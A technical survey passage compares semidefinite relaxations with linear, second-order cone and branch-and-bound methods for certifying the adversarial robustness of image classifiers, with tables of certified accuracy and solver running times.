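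Raghunathan and colleagues also compared their results with the mixed-integer method that Tjeng and Tedrake were developing at the time. On the network trained with the gradient penalty, the mixed-integer method left 30% of images uncertified and the SDP left 20%. Because the mixed-integer method is complete, it can do worse than a relaxation only by leaving images undecided when it stops, so these figures show what each method could do in the time allowed. Tjeng and Tedrake left only 4.4% and 7.2% uncertified on two convolutional networks, but those networks are more robust, and the SDP was too large to solve on them.

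### Networks ten times larger

The 2018 networks have about a thousand activations, counting inputs and neurons. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks with about 10,000 and 20,000 activations. They estimated that an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for the smaller size. Their own solver, the gradient search with the eigenvalue repair described earlier, never stores the matrix, and each step takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

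The table gives verified accuracy on 500 test images. Only the networks in the first two rows were trained in a way that makes verification easier. The colour photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes.

| Images and largest change | Network and training | Attack fails | SDP | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Fully connected, gradient penalty | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
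| Digits, 0.1 | Fully connected, small linear bound | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Fully connected, against attacks | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Convolutional, against attacks | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| Digits, 0.05 | Fully connected, ordinary | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Smaller convolutional, ordinary and against attacks | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Larger convolutional, against attacks | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

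The main results are the increases from about 1% to 88% on digits and from 6% to 40% on photographs. On the first three networks, the SDP comes within 2.4 points of the limit set by the attack. Dathathri and colleagues credit this mainly to better intermediate bounds, taken from CROWN, the fast linear method on which α-CROWN builds.

The remaining gap grows with the size of the network. It is 7 points for the convolutional digit classifier, 13 for the smaller photograph classifier and 31 for the larger one, and it was wider still in preliminary tests on larger networks. The ordinarily trained network has a gap of 19 points, even though the pixels in its input images may change by only half as much.

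The gap could come from either the relaxation or the solver. On a few small problems, the new solver's bounds were only slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver, so Dathathri and colleagues consider the relaxation the main weakness. But they could run this check only on small fully connected networks, where the gap is narrow anyway. For the convolutional networks, nobody knows the SDP's true optimum. The solver ran for a fixed number of steps, taking at most three hours per image on one graphics processor, and some of the gap may come from stopping too early.

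The same solver also handled a property that linear programs cannot express directly. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. The solver checked whether the squared distance between the original and rebuilt images stays below a threshold when those numbers change slightly. This distance is quadratic, so it fits into the SDP without further approximation. The SDP verified half of the test images for changes of about 0.5 standard deviations, while interval arithmetic verified half only for changes up to about 0.01.

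### Keeping only part of the matrix condition

Most of the computation in solving the SDP comes from requiring the whole lifted matrix to be positive semidefinite. Some newer methods give up part of this condition to run faster.

*SDP-CROWN* uses the condition only to derive its linear bounds over a Euclidean ball. Besides the large photograph classifier described earlier, the paper reports tests on eight other networks, with 200 images each, and the table shows some of them. The branch-and-bound column gives the best result from three tools, and the Lipschitz column gives the crude bound obtained by multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors.

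| Network | Attack fails | SDP-CROWN | Branch and bound | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% | 41% | 29% |
| Digits, small convolutional | 84.5% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 77.5% |
| Digits, large convolutional | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
| Photographs, about 20,000 activations | 59.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 33% |

On the paper's convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN needed between 9 and 88 seconds per image, while the branch-and-bound tools usually needed several minutes. The advantage partly reflects the choice of networks, which were all retrained to have small stretching factors. This is why even the crude product comes close on digits. The results also do not apply to input boxes, where there is no ball for bound propagation to enclose.

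In the paper's tests on the fully connected network, Chiu and Zhang's solver for the full SDP certified 53% of the images, one percentage point below the limit set by the attack, in about 20 minutes per image. The best branch-and-bound tool certified 41% in about three minutes. The full SDP was too slow for the other networks.

Maleki and colleagues proposed a compromise for input boxes in October 2026. They add variables to the triangle relaxation for squares and a small selection of products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their main experiments. If p and r stand for the squares of two variables and q for the product of those variables, they require q² ≤ pr, which is the matrix condition for a 2 × 2 block. Solvers treat this as a second-order cone constraint, which takes far less computation than a condition on a large matrix. They also limit q using products of the variables' bounds. The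 lifted ReLU equation then links each neuron's square to the selected products, with an interval replacing the products left out. When selecting products, they favour neurons with wide intervals and a strong influence on the margin.

Checking only 2 × 2 blocks misses some inconsistencies, even if every product is included. A 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere passes all the 2 × 2 tests, since (−1)² ≤ 1 · 1. It would describe three unit vectors that each point opposite to the other two, which is impossible. The quadratic form at (1, 1, 1) is 3 − 6 = −3, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite.

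On the network trained with the gradient penalty, the linear program certified 12.3% of images, the second-order cone method 52.3% and the full SDP 86.2%. The second-order cone method, a compromise between the two older methods, therefore closed a little over half of the gap between them. It took 0.31 minutes per image, while the SDP took 329 minutes, roughly a thousand times as long.

### Solving fewer semidefinite programs

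Another way to save time is to use the SDP only where a faster method has failed. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run the linear program first, then run the SDP only on the images the linear program could not certify. This is sound because one valid certificate from either method is enough. On the two 2018 networks with one hidden layer, the cascade certified 88% of images, as many as the SDP alone. The percentage of time saved equalled the percentage of images the linear program certified, which was 42% on the network trained with the gradient penalty and 82% on the other.

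Solving the SDP first without some of its constraints saved more time. On one test image, this changed all nine bounds by about 0.02% and roughly halved the time. With this step, the savings rose to 66% and 89.5%.

Maleki and colleagues then applied the same idea to single classes. An image may be easy to certify against eight wrong classes and hard against only one, so only that one needs the SDP. If the SDP fails there too, the procedure stops, because the image can no longer be certified. All rows below are for the network trained with the gradient penalty and changes of up to 0.1.

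| Procedure | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| SDP alone | 86.2% | 329 |
| Linear program, then reduced and full SDP | 86.2% | 168 |
| Second-order cones, then reduced and full SDP | 86.2% | 92 |
| All three methods, class by class | 86.2% | 71 |
| The same, with the reduced SDP first | 86.2% | 45 |

These savings are uncertain. Both papers give the same 328.98 minutes for the SDP alone, although they report different certified shares, so the newer comparison may reuse an older timing. That time also seems inconsistent with the 25 minutes that Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2018, but their figure may well be for a single SDP. Maleki and Adibi needed about 35 minutes for each wrong class, and each image has nine wrong classes.

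The linear program's results on this network vary widely between papers. It certified 3% of images in 2018, 39.5% in 2020, 42% in February 2026 and 12.3% in October 2026. The papers may have used different weights, or differed in whether they limited the input box to valid pixel values. Intermediate bounds cannot explain the spread, because interval arithmetic gives exact intervals for a single hidden layer. The SDP certified between 80% and 88% in the same papers. A cascade's computational savings depend on how many images the faster method certifies, so they are less certain than the final certified share.

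A cascade helps little when most of a hundred classes need the SDP. Boyer and colleagues therefore compared their single SDP for all wrong classes with LayerSDP, the method of Batten and colleagues, and with a version that adds 10% of Lan and colleagues' product cuts. Two of the networks classify digits and have nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons. The third sorts photographs into 100 classes. Each entry gives the number of images certified, out of those the network classifies correctly, and the average time per image.

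| Network | All classes in one SDP | LayerSDP | With product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers of 100 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s |
| Nine layers of 200 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s |
| 100 classes | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

With many classes, the combined SDP is worthwhile because it takes 35 minutes instead of 20 hours or more. With ten classes, the results are mixed. On the smaller digit network, LayerSDP certifies more images in a tenth of the time. Boyer and colleagues attribute the combined SDP's lower count to removing always-active neurons, which shrinks the matrices but replaces some exact constraints with looser ones. The product cuts certified no additional images on either digit network, and they multiplied the running time by 7 on one and 13 on the other.

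The result for 100 classes comes from a weak classifier, which got only 139 of the 1,000 images right, and the pixels could change by only 0.001. This result shows that the SDP can handle many classes at once, but not yet that it can certify an accurate network with many classes.

### Against branch-and-bound verifiers

Branch-and-bound tools dominate the field. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of seven tools on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, came first. NeuralSAT, which uses a search strategy from logic solvers, came second, and PyRAT, which encloses the possible outputs in simple geometric shapes, came third. The techniques listed for the six highest-placed tools do not include a semidefinite relaxation.

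The rules make a full SDP hard to use. The time limits for all the problems in one set may total at most six hours, and the SDP, at 329 minutes per image, would use nearly all of that on a single image of the smallest kind. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one false certificate caused by rounding would cancel fifteen correct results.

A ranking of this kind measures what a tool achieves within minutes on many types of network, not which bound is tightest. The best direct evidence on tightness comes from the fully connected network in the *SDP-CROWN* paper, where the full SDP certified 53% and branch and bound certified 41%, but this result is for one small network and a ball of inputs.

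For boxes, the closest recent comparison is by Maleki and colleagues, who tested the second-order cone method against α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks that had all been trained for certification. Both tools finished in 14 settings of the main comparison. The cone method certified more images in ten of these, the same number in three and fewer in one, and the difference never exceeded 2.7 points. Average times were similar on digits, at 43 and 40 seconds, but on photographs the cone method took 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 120.

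This is a respectable result for a method that never branches, but α,β-CROWN had only two minutes per property and a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the card it used in the competition. It ran out of memory in two other settings. The cone method finished both but certified only about 8% of images, while the attack failed on about a third of them.

### Cost or numerical failure

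Two explanations are common for the rare use of the full SDP in practice: it costs too much, and its solvers break down.

The evidence on running time is the broader of the two, because it includes networks on which the solver works well. Verifying even a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons takes hours per image. Boyer and colleagues measured an average of 13.6 hours per image for the 2018 SDP on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, using a 64-core machine.

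Numerical failure is well documented for deep networks. Ueda and colleagues saw the standard solver stop working between eight and twelve hidden layers. On the classifier with 100 classes, the solver failed on the 2018 SDP altogether. Maleki and Adibi report failures even with a single hidden layer. In one of their experiments, the linear program certified 14% of images, the SDP 22% and the cascade 36%. The first two numbers add up to the third, so the SDP must have missed every image that the linear program certified. Maleki and Adibi attribute these misses to a lack of convergence. The SDP could also have been too loose to certify some of the images, since the plain SDP is not always tighter than the triangle relaxation, but it would be surprising if that explained all the misses.

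Dathathri and colleagues' solver largely avoids both problems. Its memory use grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it gives a valid bound even if it has not converged. It still needed up to three hours per image and left a gap of 31 points on the larger photograph classifier. Computing demands therefore explain more of the method's limits than numerical failure does, but a faster and more reliable solver would not be enough for large networks if the relaxation is loose there.

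Branch and bound tightens loose bounds with every split, and its bounds are so quick to compute that it can examine thousands of subproblems in the time it takes to solve one SDP. Boyer and colleagues propose using their combined SDP inside such a search but have not yet tested this. Each split fixes a neuron as active or inactive, so the SDPs would become smaller and faster to solve as the search goes deeper.
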